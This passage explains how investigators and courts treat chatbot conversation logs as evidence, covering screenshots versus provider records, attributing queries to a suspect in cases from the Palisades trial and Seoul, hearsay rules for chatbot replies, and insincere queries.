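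A screenshot is much weaker evidence than the provider's record, because anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before taking the picture. An investigator who has only a screenshot should look for the same conversation in that record.

Investigators look at what else happened around the time a question was typed to show who typed it. Jurors in the first Palisades trial saw records from OpenAI and from Rinderknecht's phone, email, Uber account and social media. His location and emergency calls showed that he had the phone that night, and he had recorded the question himself. In Seoul, police found the conversations when they examined Kim's phone, and her questions followed events in her life, such as the first man's arrival in hospital. Kwon Yang-seop, a Korean law professor, told 동아일보 that courts are likely to treat chatbot conversations much like search terms, and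 that evidence of how the suspect used the phone would strengthen the conversations as evidence.

Investigators need to take more care when people share a home or computer. Abugharbieh lived with Limon and a third roommate. If the question of 13 April came from a computer they all used, prosecutors would want evidence of something only he could have done at about the same time, such as sending a message to his family. A fingerprint unlock would help, but it identifies who opened the phone, not necessarily who was holding it ten minutes later.

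The chatbot's replies raise a different legal issue. American courts restrict hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. A defendant's own words are generally exempt when prosecutors use them. Courts can admit a chatbot's reply to show what the user had seen before he acted, because that use doesn't depend on whether the reply was correct.

Even when investigators can prove that a suspect wrote a query, the query may not be sincere. Rinderknecht's recording is unusually good evidence that he asked about the cigarette, but the prosecution's theory was that he asked in order to mislead anyone who later read the log.
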